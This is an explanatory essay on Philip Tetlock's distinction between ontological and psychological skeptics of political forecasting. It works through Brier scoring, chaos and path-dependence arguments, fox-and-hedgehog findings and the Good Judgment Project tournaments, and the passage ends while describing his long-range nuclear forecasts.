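# Tetlock's ontological and psychological skeptics about prediction

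## The two kinds of skeptic and what separates them

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent about forty years collecting political forecasts and checking them against what happened. He ran his first forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union, he says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism. On a typical question, the expert spread ten points among three outcomes. The economist Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent, or somewhere between. The experts made about 28,000 predictions, most of which had reached their target dates by 2003, according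 to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Princeton University Press published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, and Tetlock (2017) added a preface to the second edition on the research done since.

Some colleagues thought it hopeless to try to measure political judgment. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his book, Tetlock (2005) answers the relativists, who doubt that any neutral standard for political judgment exists. Chapter 2 turns to skeptics who accept keeping score but expect the scores to reflect only luck. If they are right, ranking experts is like ranking coin tossers, and there are no habits of mind behind good forecasts to find. Tetlock therefore had to address their objection before he could rank anyone.

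Tetlock calls both kinds radical skeptics. They hold that skill at forecasting politics is an illusion, except for predictions anyone could make, such as that war would not break out in Scandinavia in the 1990s. So an expert can't refute them by getting easy questions right. The expert has to beat well-informed amateurs and what Tetlock calls extrapolation algorithms, which are simple rules that predict no change, the continuation of a recent trend, or the base rate (how often an outcome occurs in similar cases).

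*Why prediction is pointless* (Collins, 2016) summarises Tetlock's account of the two intellectual lineages behind these skeptics. Ontological skeptics blame the world, and say politics would be just as unpredictable if we were all much smarter. Large events do grow from small causes, but these skeptics insist, in Tetlock's words, on "the impossibility of picking the influential acorns before the fact". Psychological skeptics blame the human mind, which they say misses or distorts whatever predictability exists. They need not say how much exists, because they doubt "our ability to distill predictive patterns from the hurly-burly of current events".

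Meliorists disagree with both kinds of skeptic. They hold that some people forecast better than others and that forecasting can improve. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues express this modest claim by saying that forecasting far ahead "is fallible but failure is not inevitable". Meliorists expect pockets of predictability, and they expect people with the right skills to be better at finding them. The paper treats radical skepticism and meliorism as ideal types, so real people need not fit either description exactly.

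### Scoring a forecast

We need a measure of error before we can say how much of it comes from the world and how much from the forecaster's mind. Tetlock uses the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

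A single Brier score combines two abilities, one of which is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which events happen. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton about experts who were 90 percent confident of things that happened about 70 percent of the time. Their calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and their average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as that of someone who says 50 percent to everything. Saying 70 percent would have lowered their score to 0.21, so overconfidence alone erased their advantage over that person.

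Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 50 percent each time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and her Brier score is 0.25. A second forecaster says 80 percent for five of the events, four of which happen, and 20 percent for the other five, one of which happens. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she has split the events into groups whose frequencies are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the overall rate of 0.5. This lowers her Brier score by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

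When the skeptics say that forecasting skill does not exist, they mostly mean skill at discrimination, because anyone who knows the base rate can be well calibrated by repeating it.

### The rat and the undergraduates

In chapter 2, Tetlock describes a demonstration he had watched thirty years earlier that pitted a class of Yale undergraduates against a Norwegian rat. Both had to predict which side of a T-shaped maze food would appear on. A random process put it on the left 60 percent of the time and on the right 40 percent, and neither the students nor the rat knew this. The rat settled on the left and was correct about 60 percent of the time. The students looked for patterns, ended up choosing each side about as often as food appeared there, and were correct about 52 percent of the time.

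A student who says "left" on 60 percent of trials, with no idea where the food is, will be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of them by saying left and on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 by saying right, which adds up to 52 percent. So the students are wrong 48 times in a hundred. Even the best strategy, always saying "left," would be wrong 40 times, because the food's location can't be fully predicted. Ontological skeptics are concerned with those 40 errors, and psychological skeptics with the other eight, which come from how the students think.

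Brier scores allow the same split in a more general form. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when f equals p. The first term is therefore the lowest expected score anyone can achieve without further information. In the maze it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which a steady forecast of 0.6 achieves. Picking sides with full confidence does much worse, because every miss then adds a whole point. The expected score is 0.40 for the rat's strategy and 0.48 for the students'.

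Tetlock's explanation is that people are "deterministic thinkers with an aversion to probabilistic strategies". That is a little hard on the students, who had not been told that the sequence was random. If the food had simply alternated between left and right, a student would soon have been right every time, while a rat that always went left would have been right half the time. Looking for patterns put the students eight points behind only because there were none to find, and Tetlock himself credits the habit with agriculture and antibiotics. He still thinks it makes political predictions less accurate. If incumbents win 80 percent of the time and we know little else, he advises, we should predict the incumbent. Someone who instead predicted the incumbent only 80 percent of the time would be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time, twelve points less than someone who always did.

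One rat and one class prove little about political experts, even if the demonstration did, as Tetlock says, replicate classic experiments. It is a good test case because the experimenter chose p and therefore knew the floor on error. Nobody knows that floor in politics. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock describes an "optimal forecasting frontier", beyond which forecasts cannot improve, and an effort to push political forecasting towards it. But we cannot rerun history to find out where that frontier lies. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we will never know whether the true annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 percent, in which case we were lucky, or a billion times smaller.

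A poor forecasting record alone isn't enough to tell which skeptic is right. Experts who do no better than chance may be trying to predict unpredictable events, as the ontological skeptic believes, or missing patterns they could have used, as the psychological skeptic believes. But if another method, such as a crude rule, does better on the same questions, then the events were partly predictable and the experts failed to see how.

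### When the information exists but the forecaster lacks it

Suppose the experimenter had written out the random sequence the night before. Anyone who saw the list would predict every trial correctly and score zero, eliminating the forty points of error that seemed to come from the world itself. Now suppose the experimenter instead tossed a weighted coin just before each trial, so no list existed. The students could not tell the two set-ups apart. Their best forecast is 0.6 in both cases, and their expected score is the same. "Unpredictable" can therefore mean unpredictable in principle, or only unpredictable with the information available.

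Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) treat the probability of a unique event as a belief given the available evidence. On that view, 0.6 is the right probability for a student, and 1 or 0 is the right one for whoever holds the list. The floor in the formula therefore always depends on what a person knows.

The maze is awkward for both camps. The students' minds are not at fault, because a perfect reasoner in the same seat would also be wrong 40 percent of the time. That seems to support the ontological skeptic, whose test is whether being smarter would help. But nothing about the maze made prediction impossible, since a glance at a piece of paper would have been enough.

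Political judgments often concern facts that are already settled but hidden from the people judging them. In his first chapter, Tetlock discusses the American belief, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some people in Baghdad could have known whether it did, but outsiders had only fragmentary evidence. Part of the outsiders' error came from missing information and part, perhaps, from misreading the information they had, and it is hard to say afterward how much each contributed.

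The ontological skeptics' own examples also make the two kinds of skeptic hard to separate. A chaotic system can be fully deterministic, so someone with exact measurements of its starting point could predict it. Tetlock and colleagues include among the core beliefs of radical skepticism the idea that noise in the world and the insensitivity of our measures combine to hide the small changes that matter, which is a claim about both the world and our instruments.

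The most workable reading seems to be that the ontological skeptic is talking about information nobody could have obtained in time. The total error then has three parts: the error that would remain after the best possible use of all obtainable information, the error from not obtaining some of that information, and the error from making poor use of the information one had. The psychological skeptic's claim concerns only the third. What counts as obtainable depends on the budget, and it changes when someone launches a satellite or recruits a spy.

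Tetlock and colleagues reason that if forecasters know roughly the same things and disagree because of random errors, a simple average will cancel the errors. If they disagree because each knows something the others don't, an average wastes part of that knowledge. In that case, it should work better to measure how far each forecaster has moved from the base rate and combine those movements. Comparing the two methods therefore gives a rough indication of whether the problem is random error in people's judgment or information spread among them.

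### What depends on the diagnosis

If the mind is at fault, one could train forecasters, select the good ones, average their answers, or use an algorithm instead. All of these remedies help with the eight points in the maze, the gap between the students' 52 percent accuracy and the 60 percent they could have reached. Telling the students "it is random, so always say left" recovers all eight points, as does an algorithm that copies the rat. Averaging also works if the students choose independently of one another. In a class of about a hundred, the majority would vote left on nearly every trial and be right almost 60 percent of the time. None of these remedies recovers the other forty points, between 60 percent and perfect accuracy. A thoroughgoing psychological skeptic may doubt that training changes anybody, but has no reason to doubt the algorithm, since it doesn't rely on human judgment.

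If the world itself makes prediction fail, better forecasters and better working conditions should not raise accuracy at all, and Tetlock and colleagues hold radical skeptics to that prediction. The sensible course is then to stop paying for forecasts and prepare for surprise, by keeping reserves and preferring plans that can be reversed and that do tolerably well whatever happens. If the problem is missing information, the sensible course is instead to find out more, where that is possible without excessive expense or effort.

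A wrong diagnosis does harm in either direction. Skeptics worry that governments will be falsely reassured and act boldly on a number because it came from a tournament. Tetlock worries more about people giving up too soon. In a master class recorded by Edge (2015), he said that people who think better forecasting is impossible will not try it, and that decision-makers who agree with them will not buy it, so the pessimism partly fulfils itself. Pessimism can also be convenient for forecasters. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that experts who had initially thought themselves good forecasters sounded like radical skeptics once their results were in.

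A person can hold both views, because they concern different parts of the same error, and both are correct in the maze. Someone can believe, for example, that no one could have named the year a particular regime would fall, and also that most of the experts who tried were far too sure of themselves.

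## The arguments each side gives

Tetlock collects four arguments for the ontological skeptic, which come from economics, the mathematics of chaos, game theory and the study of accidents.

### Path dependence

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on early, often accidental steps that later steps reinforce. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference between left and right. The more drivers use one side, the more reason the others have to join them, so everybody ends up on the same side. A dog running into the road may determine which side that is. Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more people take it. The skeptic argues that increasing returns let tiny early events decide large outcomes, and that nobody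 can predict those outcomes because nobody can observe all the events in time.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives payoffs from a later version of Arthur's model. Technologies A and B compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half of them get 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Everyone also gets 0.1 for each earlier buyer of the technology they choose. Once A leads by more than 20 buyers, this adds more than 2 to its relative payoff, so even people who started out preferring B choose A, and the lead can only grow. Until then the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. On average it takes about 440 buyers before one technology has won for good. An observer who knows every payoff can predict that one technology will take the whole market and that each has a 50 percent chance, but not which one it will be.

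Increasing returns can also lock in an inferior technology. In a second set of payoffs, A is worth 10 to everybody at first and gains 0.1 with each purchase, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more at that moment. After 90 purchases A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all been of B. This outcome is inefficient but easy to predict, since A wins every time. The skeptic has to show only that outcomes are unpredictable, whether or not they are inefficient.

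Much of the controversy over path dependence is about whether it leads to inefficient outcomes. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he calls manifestly inefficient, citing a report that the rival Dvorak layout is 35 percent faster. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call its inferiority a misconception. This does little to weaken the skeptic's case, because if several keyboards were about equally good, a forecaster in the 1870s could not have picked the winner by comparing their quality.

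Foresight is a more serious difficulty. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, ask whether markets lock in to mistakes that people could recognise and correct. In the second example, B's owner could sell below cost to early buyers and raise the price later. If owners do this, the better technology wins, and a forecaster only needs to know which one is better. Puffert replies that the cases economists cite typically involve imperfect foresight, so neither buyers nor sellers knew which outcome to aim for.

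Tetlock himself counters with negative feedback, in which a move in one direction provokes reactions that push back. In an example he takes from the oil historian Daniel Yergin, some observers of the industry predicted in the early 1980s that the greatest triumphs of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, were behind it. They reasoned that the price rises of the late 1970s would encourage people to save energy, look for more oil and develop other fuels, which would bring prices down. Their prediction had held up when Tetlock wrote. Arthur's model behaves in the same way if each technology becomes less attractive as more people buy it. Neither technology can then get far ahead, and the market approaches an even split regardless of small events.

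One successful forecast picked out afterwards is weak evidence, because we do not know how many observers used the same reasoning and were wrong. But the forecast does show that the skeptic must establish which kind of feedback dominates in a given case. Even where increasing returns dominate, the unpredictable period may be short. The engineer George Stephenson took the width of his railway tracks from the coal tramways near Newcastle where he had worked, and Puffert reports that over half of the world's railway routes now use that width. Few people could have predicted this. But Stephenson's width has been the most common since the late 1820s, so a forecaster who predicted then that it would remain so would have been right ever since.

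### Small changes in complex systems

Complexity theorists see history as a series of shocks passing through networks too intricate for anyone to follow. Collins quotes Tetlock's account of an example that the economist Deirdre McCloskey took from ecology. Let x be the size of a deer population as a fraction of the largest possible one. Then

next year's x = b × x × (1 − x)

More deer produce more young, but they also exhaust the food and attract wolves, and b in the equation sets how steeply growth turns into decline. With b at 3.94, a population of 0.5 rises to 0.985 the next year and falls to 0.058 the year after. McCloskey ran the equation with b at 3.94 and again at 3.935. The two populations stayed almost identical for several years, then diverged sharply around year 25.

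The difference between the two values of b is about an eighth of one percent, which is too small to measure in a real herd. If societies behave like this, differences too small to detect will eventually decide what happens. The historian Joel Mokyr likens the search for the origins of the Industrial Revolution to research on Jewish dissenters around the time of Christ. In both cases, the historian is looking for something that seemed insignificant at first and later changed the life of everyone in the West.

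Better measurement extends predictions surprisingly little. When b is 4, errors double each year on average, so an error of one part in a thousand grows to the size of the whole range in about ten years, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An error of one part in a million takes about twenty. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore adds only about 3.3 years. A thousandfold gain adds ten steps, which would be very useful if a step in politics lasted a year but nearly useless if it lasted a day.

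But small changes don't always matter much in the same equation. The ecologist Robert May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, shows that when b is between 1 and 3, the population settles at 1 − 1/b wherever it starts. It settles at 0.600 when b is 2.5 and at 0.601 when b is 2.505, so McCloskey's small change makes almost no difference, even after a century. Chaos begins only when b reaches about 3.57. The example therefore shows what would follow if politics were chaotic, but not that politics is chaotic. Parts of politics may be chaotic only some of the time, and *Scientism without Tears* (1995), part of a debate among philosophers of history, examines the idea that such complexity is local to particular times and places.

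Even in the chaotic region, the range of outcomes stays predictable. With b at 3.94, the population eventually moves between 0.058 and 0.985, and with b at 3.935, between 0.063 and 0.984. The two histories have nearly the same limits, although they differ in almost every year. When b is 4, one can also calculate that the population will be below a tenth of its maximum in about 20 percent of years. May points out that a probabilistic description may suit such a system even though nothing in it is random. A forecaster who used those probabilities for a distant year would be well calibrated but would show no discrimination, so a good part of the skeptic's argument still holds.

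### Players who second-guess each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins a penny if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny if they differ. If Odd favours heads even slightly, Even should always play heads. Odd should then switch to tails, Even should follow, and so on. The switching stops only if both play heads half the time at random, because then neither has a pattern to exploit. Even an outsider who understands the game perfectly will then predict only half of the moves correctly.

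Skeptics argue that political opponents have reason to be unpredictable when the stakes are high. If the enemy can predict which of two mountain passes a general will choose, it will be waiting there, so good generals make themselves unpredictable. Skeptics often compare this with the stock market. If traders knew that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, pushing up the price, so only unforeseen news would move it tomorrow.

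However, a forecaster can know the odds of a move without knowing the move. Suppose Even wins seven pennies instead of one when both coins show heads, while Odd's payoffs stay the same. If Odd plays heads with probability q, Even can expect 7q − (1 − q), or 8q − 1, from playing heads, and (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, from playing tails. Odd has to make these equal by setting q to 0.2, or Even can exploit the difference. A forecaster who knows the payoffs should therefore give Odd an 80 percent chance of playing tails. The expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 in the original game.

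Real players are also less random than the theory requires. In laboratory games people switch between heads and tails too often, which lets a skilled opponent predict their next move more than half the time. Professional tennis players also switch directions too often when they serve, although footballers taking penalties are close to random. In financial markets, thousands of well-paid rivals look for patterns and trade on them until they disappear, but few political situations have that kind of competition.

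Many games don't require bluffing, and a player with one clearly best move is easy to predict. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who uses game theory to make forecasts, reaches the opposite conclusion from the skeptics. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he argues that good prediction comes from using logic and evidence to trace the causal path from facts to outcomes. The skeptics can answer that some games, such as Arthur's island, have several stable outcomes, and that theory alone cannot show which one will occur. But theory can still rule out many outcomes, such as half of the island's drivers staying on each side of the road.

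### Explaining a crash and predicting one

The last of the four arguments is that explaining an event afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Tetlock's example is the crash of a Western Airlines jet in 1979. Investigators could list five causes, but Tetlock doubts that any one of them was necessary, or that all five together were enough. The crash might not have happened if a truck had been parked in a slightly different place. Pilots are often tired, the weather is often bad and radio messages are often cryptic, but nearly all flights under these conditions land safely. Tetlock says that a statistician who used such causes to predict crashes would do very badly. Skeptics expect models of wars, revolutions, elections and currency crises to predict badly too.

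This is partly because an accident investigator and a forecaster start with different knowledge. The investigator is uncertain only about facts that are already settled, which is one of the two kinds of uncertainty in Alquist's *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*. She knows the plane crashed and can search backwards for possible causes, while a forecaster has to consider every flight and everything that might go wrong on it.

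This argument tells us little about whether the world is indeterminate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flight in a million crashes, and that five causes are each present on 80 percent of the flights that crash and 20 percent of those that don't, independently of one another. Each cause then makes a crash about four times as likely, and all five together multiply the risk by 4⁵, or 1,024, to about one in a thousand. Someone who predicted a crash whenever all five were present would be wrong about 999 times out of 1,000. Yet the outcome could be completely determined by details that the list leaves out, such as the position of the truck. The argument works equally well in a deterministic world, provided that the event is rare and has many weak causes.

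Knowing a cause does little to predict a crash mainly because crashes are rare. A cause of the same strength would help much more with an event that happens half the time, raising its probability from 50 to 80 percent. The example therefore applies better to revolutions than to elections. Even for crashes, knowing the causes is useful. An airline that learns that fatigue makes a crash four times as likely can prevent crashes by resting its pilots, even if it never learns which flights would have crashed.

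### Four doubts about the forecaster's mind

All these arguments would apply even to a forecaster with a perfect mind. Psychological skeptics think actual forecasters fall far short of that, and Tetlock gives four reasons, each of which also suggests a remedy.

People prefer simplicity, which psychologists have tested by asking them to predict an outcome from several unreliable cues. In an example from Tetlock that Collins quotes, intelligent people struggle, even with a lot of practice, to learn that an effect becomes more likely when one factor is falling, a second is rising and a third is in the middle. Outside the laboratory, people often seize on the most superficially similar past case and assume the present one will turn out the same way. If this is the problem, forecasters should choose the cues and let a statistical formula combine them, and they should look at a whole set of past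 cases instead of one. But fitting a formula requires many similar cases, which exist for elections but not for collapses of nuclear superpowers.

People also dislike ambiguity and dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. To learn from history we have to guess what would have happened otherwise, and Tetlock says people tend to guess whatever their ideology suggests. They also find it hard to admit that a policy they detest did some good. Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history nearly went another way in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (1998). Experts, especially those who liked simple and settled answers, rejected such near misses when they threatened a favourite theory. He calls this the "I-was-not-almost-wrong" defence.

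One remedy is to write down in advance what would count as being wrong and have someone else score the forecasts. Another is to average forecasts from people with different politics. Bueno de Mesquita observes in his Cato Unbound essay that Republicans, Democrats and libertarians know the same essential facts about the American economy and still disagree about what to do. Where their biases are opposed, averaging will cancel some of the error. A third is to choose forecasters who look for evidence against their own views. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) reports three studies in which people estimated uncertain quantities. Of the traits measured, including grit and the enjoyment of thinking, only this open-mindedness predicted performance, because open-minded people gathered more information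 before estimating. That supports selecting such people, but it doesn't show that people can learn the trait.

The need for control may be harder to correct. Tetlock suggests that the main function of political beliefs is "to promote the comforting illusion of predictability", and that forecasting accurately is secondary. *Misplaced certainty and simple thinking* (2024) hypothesizes that people who claim more certainty than they can have may want the world to be simple so that they can feel in control of it. Teaching such people probability might achieve little, since they could understand it and still prefer the comforting belief. Paying forecasters for accuracy, or publishing their scores, seems more promising because comfortable mistakes would then hurt their income or reputation.

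The last problem is the refusal to accept randomness, which lost the Yale students eight points in the maze. In politics it often takes the form of base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate too little weight. For example, forecasters may give more weight to a vivid story of how a government might fall than to how rarely similar governments fall. Suppose such governments fall in 2 percent of years and the story persuades a forecaster to say 40 percent. If she has no other useful information, her expected Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98 + (0.40 − 0.02)², or about 0.16. She would have expected a score of about 0.02 if she had forecast the base rate. Forecasters can avoid this error by starting from the base rate and moving away from it only for evidence that has proved informative before.

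People who refuse to accept randomness also read too much into short runs of success. If 1,000 people answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get every answer right, and some of those would probably give an impressive explanation for their success. Longer records reduce this problem. With twenty questions, the chance that any of the 1,000 would get a perfect score is only about one in a thousand.

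## What the forecasting records show

### Experts, darts and formulas

Both kinds of skeptic expect experts to do no better than a crude rule, and Tetlock's 2005 study tested that expectation. Most of his three-answer questions were about outcomes one to five years ahead. Some accounts put the number of forecasts at 82,361 instead of about 28,000 because they count each probability separately, and a prediction usually contained three.

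Tetlock compared the experts with a dart-throwing chimp, which gives each of the three answers the same chance. That strategy has an average Brier score of 2/9, or about 0.22. The experts typically had doctorates and averaged 12 years in their field, yet Collins reports that they barely beat the chimp and did no better on their own subject than on others. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and statistical models that predict a variable from earlier values of itself and of related variables did much better still.

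An expert can beat the chimp and still lose to a crude rule just by being overconfident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the status quo survives 60 percent of the time and each of the other two outcomes happens 20 percent of the time. A forecaster who always gives those base rates scores about 0.19. An expert who always puts 80 percent on one outcome and 10 percent on each of the others, and is right about the favourite 60 percent of the time, gets a worse score of about 0.21.

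The simple rules beat the experts using only information that the experts had or could have looked up, which supports the psychological skeptic. The ontological skeptic can partly answer that a rule of "more of the same" succeeds because most things don't change much, which nobody denied. Its success doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the changes that did occur. This answer works less well against the statistical models, but they need long, regular series of data, which exist for economic growth but not for coups.

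The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the study made the chimp look too good. The questions were hard, and the possible answers left out absurd ones, such as economic growth of a million percent. Suppose a question had a fourth answer that never came true. The chimp would give it a quarter of its probability, and any expert who gave it zero would score better without knowing anything more about the other three. This is a fair objection to the comparison with the chimp, but it doesn't excuse the experts' results against the extrapolation rules. Collins offers a better excuse, that the experts were filling in a survey, probably off the top of their heads and with nothing at stake.

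In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, although Friedman thinks these flaws can be corrected.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Experts' scores varied with their style of thinking but not with their years of experience. If luck explained why some experts did better than others, style of thinking should not have been related to their scores. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand ideas and piece together evidence that may conflict. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs.

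Foxes also learned more from surprises. An expert who is 80 percent sure of her theory might give an event a 20 percent chance if the theory is right and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong. If the event happens, her confidence should fall to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or 57 percent, by Bayes' rule. Foxes made about 59 percent of the change that their own earlier answers required, while hedgehogs made 19 percent. In this example, a fox would end up 66 percent sure of her theory and a hedgehog 76 percent.

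Averaging the hedgehogs' forecasts largely cancelled out their mistakes. The average beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat only about 70 percent of individual foxes. An unforeseeable event would tend to push everyone's error in the same direction, so the errors that cancelled came mostly from the hedgehogs themselves, who believed in different big ideas.

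Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the possibilities into scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among foxes, who could imagine more ways for things to happen. Even after Tetlock had them rescale the numbers, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

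Hedgehogs who had forecast badly said they had nearly been right, had made the safer mistake, or would be proved right in the long run. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for near misses and safer mistakes, but hedgehogs still scored worse than foxes. Appeals to the long run fail because the hedgehogs disagreed with one another about where history was going, so most of them had to be wrong. The unsuccessful forecasters' late conversion to radical skepticism is therefore poor evidence for it. The difference between foxes and hedgehogs counts against the view that forecasting success is all luck, but nearly everything else in the 2005 record fits the psychological skeptic's view.

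### The Good Judgment Project

The 2005 study observed experts without trying to improve their forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, then ran four annual tournaments from 2011 to 2015 to test whether anyone could make forecasters better. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää (2023) counts five university research groups, over 20,000 forecasters, over 500 questions and over a million forecasts. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project.

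Tetlock's group won IARPA's forecasting tournament. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report that the group's Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of the official control group, the rival teams and a market in which intelligence analysts with classified information traded forecasts. The questions were moderately difficult because IARPA wanted events with a prior probability between 10 and 90 percent.

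The project randomly assigned forecasters to take a short course in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams. The course taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Because the assignment was random, we can attribute differences between the groups to the course and the teamwork. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2 percent superforecasters and put them in teams together. Tetlock and colleagues estimated the gain from training at 8 to 12 percent and the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25 to 40 percent.

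Tetlock has said that superforecasters looking about 400 days ahead were roughly as accurate as ordinary forecasters looking about 80 days ahead. So the difficulty ordinary forecasters had beyond 80 days cannot be due entirely to the world being unpredictable. But superforecasters also became less accurate the further ahead they looked, which is what an ontological skeptic would expect.

About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status the following year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If luck alone had put them in the top 2 percent, only about 2 percent would have stayed there. The figure somewhat exaggerates their individual skill, because by then they were helping one another.

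The group's algorithm for combining forecasts also helped. It averaged them and then moved the result towards 0 or 100 percent, which forecasters call extremizing. Suppose two people start at 50 percent and each has an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and say 84 percent.

### Where the gains came from

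*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used the project's data to separate three sources of error. In its example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25 percent. Someone who has seen the first toss should say 0 or 50 percent, depending on how it landed, and that variation reflects real information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time is biased and will say 36 percent. Noise arises when a forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, so that she also says 0 or 50 percent but her answers have no connection with the outcome.

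In the model, a real event happens if Z, the hidden sum of all relevant past and future signals, is above zero. Bias is how far a forecaster's impression of Z is off on average, information is the covariance of that impression with Z, and noise is the remaining variance. Z is scaled so that perfect information equals 1. Satopää and colleagues compared untrained individuals with superforecasters on 140 questions, 30 days before each was settled.

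| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Less noise accounts for about half of the modelled improvement, less bias for about a third and more information for the rest. Bias here means a tendency to expect too much change, since the researchers had worded every question so that "yes" meant a departure from the status quo. The probability course helped individuals almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues conclude that discipline may matter more than creativity, whereas earlier accounts had praised superforecasters for spotting subtle clues.

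In this model, "noise" includes overconfidence and might also include errors in the model itself, although the method recovered the right values from simulated data. The same researchers later studied ways of combining forecasts, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021). Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex formulas also reduced bias and extracted more information.

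Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing noise would cut error by roughly half, and that bias and missing information account for about a quarter each. These shares are averages over the different orders of correcting the three faults, so the small share for missing information is weaker evidence against the ontological skeptic than it seems. If we use the model's formulas to remove all of an untrained forecaster's bias and noise but leave her information at 0.32, her expected score is still about 0.13, compared with 0.16 for someone who only repeats the base rate. She would need more information to score much lower. Superforecasters had more, so some of the missing information was obtainable. We can't tell from the model how much of the remaining gap, from 0.60 to 1, consists of signals nobody could have had 30 days ahead.

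The tournaments support the psychological skeptic's account of why forecasters make errors, but not the claim that those errors can't be corrected. They provide less evidence about the ontological skeptic's claim, because the questions were moderately difficult and resolved quickly.

### The five-year limit

In the data from Tetlock's 2005 book, experts' accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. The book had no data bearing directly on forecasts beyond five years, and Tetlock and colleagues reject the common claim that it proved such forecasts futile. Tetlock is partly to blame for the misunderstanding. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", and that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious.

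Older forecasts do little to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found few lessons in past forecasting exercises, because many of the forecasts were too vague to score and hardly any gave a probability.

Tetlock had also collected a few longer forecasts on the side. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, which of 21 countries or groups would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. He chose slow-motion variables, which rarely change over decades, to give the forecasters a chance of being right. They spent about a minute on each country. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers.

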